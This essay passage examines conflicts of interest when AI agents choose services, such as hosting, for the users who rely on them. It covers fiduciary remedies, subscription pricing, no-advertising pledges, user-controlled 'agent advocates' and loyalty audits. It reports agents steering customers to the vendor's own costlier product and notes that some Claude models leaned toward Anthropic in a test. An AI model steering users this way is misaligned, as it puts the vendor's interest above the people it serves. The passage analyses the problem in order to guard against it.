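Lange, who argues that vendors owe users fiduciary duties, adds a third option to the SEC's two. A vendor must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect the vendor's judgment, and if it can do neither, it must stop the activity. The table applies these rules to the hosting vendor.

| Option | What the vendor would have to do | What it would cost or leave unsolved |
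|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Sell its hosting business | The agent and the hosting may work together less well |
| Neutralise | Keep hosting sales from influencing the agent's training and instructions | The agent may still have a bias from its training data |
| Cease | Stop the agent from choosing hosting | The firm has to choose for itself or find another agent |

Removing the conflict could be expensive for the principal. If the vendor's hosting costs $1,050 a month but saves the firm $120 a month in staff time, it is effectively $70 a month cheaper than the $1,000 rival. The firm could lose that saving if the vendor sold the hosting business and the two products stopped working together.

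Lange proposes four ways to neutralise a conflict. The company should separate the staff responsible for keeping users engaged from those who design how the assistant treats users, have independent reviewers examine the assistant's training and testing, record the reasons for company decisions, and make identifiable people answerable for them. For the hosting vendor, separating these roles would mean that nobody with a hosting sales target could write the agent's instructions.

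Lange thinks conflicts are harder to neutralise in AI assistants than in financial advice. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but an assistant's developer may train it towards the same engagement measures that bring in money. Training on a signal that users have really benefited creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to that benefit, and using them becomes a question of loyalty if the company knows they mislead but doesn't correct them because it wants to keep people engaged.

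Hosting sales are more like the adviser's commission, because a developer doesn't need to include them in an agent's training. Separating the teams should therefore help more with hosting sales than with engagement. But it would not remove a preference that came from the training data, so the vendor would also have to measure that preference and remove it through training.

Lange objects that correcting an assistant's behaviour leaves the conflict in place, since the vendor still has the same interest and makes its next decision under the same pressure. That is a good reason to keep testing after a correction, but the correction is still useful because a firm whose agent now picks the $1,000 service saves $200 a month, whatever its vendor would prefer.

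### Paying for the agent

When only the principal pays for an agent, the vendor has no commission to pursue. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article by the American law firm ZwillGen, suggests that regulators could prohibit developers from accepting payments that make their revenue conflict with users' interests.

The principal may have to pay more for the agent. In the earlier example of 400 hosting purchases, steering cost the customers $16,800 a month and earned the vendor $25,200. If the vendor stopped steering and recovered all of its lost profit through subscriptions, each of the 400 customers would save an average of $42 a month but pay $63 more, a net loss of $21. Competition would probably keep the vendor from raising its price that far, and customers could at least see what they were paying. But a household that relies on a free agent funded by commissions might end up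 with no agent.

Payment by the principal also creates conflicts. Langbein cites a similar problem in medicine that the US Supreme Court described in 2000. A doctor who earns a fee for each treatment has a reason to treat too much, and a health plan that receives a fixed fee has a reason to treat too little. AI vendors face the same choice between charging by use and charging a flat subscription, as Feng's model showed. ZwillGen points out that a product can be safe and work as intended while sacrificing the user's interest to save resources. A subscription could promise a minimum search, such as quotes from ten hosting companies, so that a customer could tell when the agent had done less.

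A subscription gives the vendor an even stronger interest in keeping the customer. Lange wants users to be able to take their history with them when they leave, where this is technically possible. If a firm could move its records and settings to another agent in an afternoon, the vendor would have to rely more on good service to keep it.

### Promises to carry no advertising

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising and said that advertisers would not influence its answers. It also promised to explain its reasons if it changed this policy. Users could easily check part of such a promise, because they would notice an ordinary advertisement. A hidden payment for a better recommendation would be harder to detect.

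A vendor that gives up advertising still has an interest in its own products and reputation. Some Claude models leaned towards Anthropic in Betley and colleagues' job test, although no advertiser was involved. A developer's promise also does not necessarily bind a deployer such as Amazon.

### Agents without a platform behind them

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes changing who controls the agent. It distinguishes "platform agents", which serve companies that dominate or hope to dominate search, shopping or communication, from "agent advocates", which act only for their users. An advocate could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. It could search a marketplace for the user without showing them the marketplace's advertisements, or deal directly with a seller's agent.

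Kapoor and colleagues think this will require help from governments. A small company could build an advocate on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its customers would then depend on the model's developer not changing its strategy. They therefore want publicly funded open models and affordable computing power. They also want regulators to stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents, as Amazon does.

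Open standards would let agents from different companies communicate. Each agent would carry credentials that identified who was responsible for it and could also certify that it owed its principal a fiduciary duty. Independent clearing houses would watch for fraud and collusion between agents, which would help because even an independent, loyal agent can be deceived by another.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several objections. People may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and earlier attempts to reduce the platforms' power have often failed. The companies that make advocates will also want profits, and might later turn their products into platform agents. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents are more likely to succeed than earlier projects because they can work across several services, which makes it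 easier for users to leave any one of them.

An advocate might win customers this way, but its maker would still need a reason to stay loyal to them. A small company with an open model can accept a hotel's commission as easily as a large one with a closed model. A ban on commissions, or a contract that forbids them, would still be necessary.

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, has been working on this part of the problem. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* treats the agent and the organisation that operates it as one system, and argues that the consumer needs to be able to trust both. It proposes guarantees at five levels:

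- The operator's own rules make serving the consumer its main obligation.
- The operator uses her data only for her benefit.
- The agent's instructions and tools follow her preferences.
- Its communications with other agents make clear what she has authorised.
- It verifies her identity and makes payments securely.

The first level matters most for the conflict of interest because the operator controls the other four. A nonprofit has no shareholders demanding a share of each sale, but it still needs income and might be tempted to take commissions, so its rules would have to forbid them explicitly.

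Consumer Reports and Stanford researchers held a workshop on loyal agents in April 2025. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes three positions a provider could take. It could accept a fiduciary's duty of loyalty, take on limited duties as a contractor, or supply the agent as a tool and leave the risk with the user. The article suggests that accepting a fiduciary duty could attract customers who want an agent they can trust. Participants also proposed independent audits and simulated purchases to check whether an agent was as loyal as its provider claimed. Without such tests, a dishonest provider could charge as much as an honest one, because customers can't easily tell a loyal agent from one that is only advertised as loyal.

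### Running the model at home

A firm can run an open model on its own machines, which takes almost all control away from the developer. The firm pays for its own computing, so it can decide whether a longer search is worth the cost. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues expected capable agents to remain too demanding for personal devices for some time, so they also considered private clouds.

The firm takes on the maintenance and security that a vendor would otherwise provide. The model's licence may also restrict how the firm uses it. Kapoor and colleagues think Meta and Google would probably forbid using their open models to take business from their platforms. Lange leaves open whether the developer, the local operator or nobody would owe fiduciary duties in this arrangement.

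If an agent that the firm controls completely gets its list of hosting services from a search service that sells the top position, the firm may still buy from a sponsor, even though it has removed the vendor's interest.
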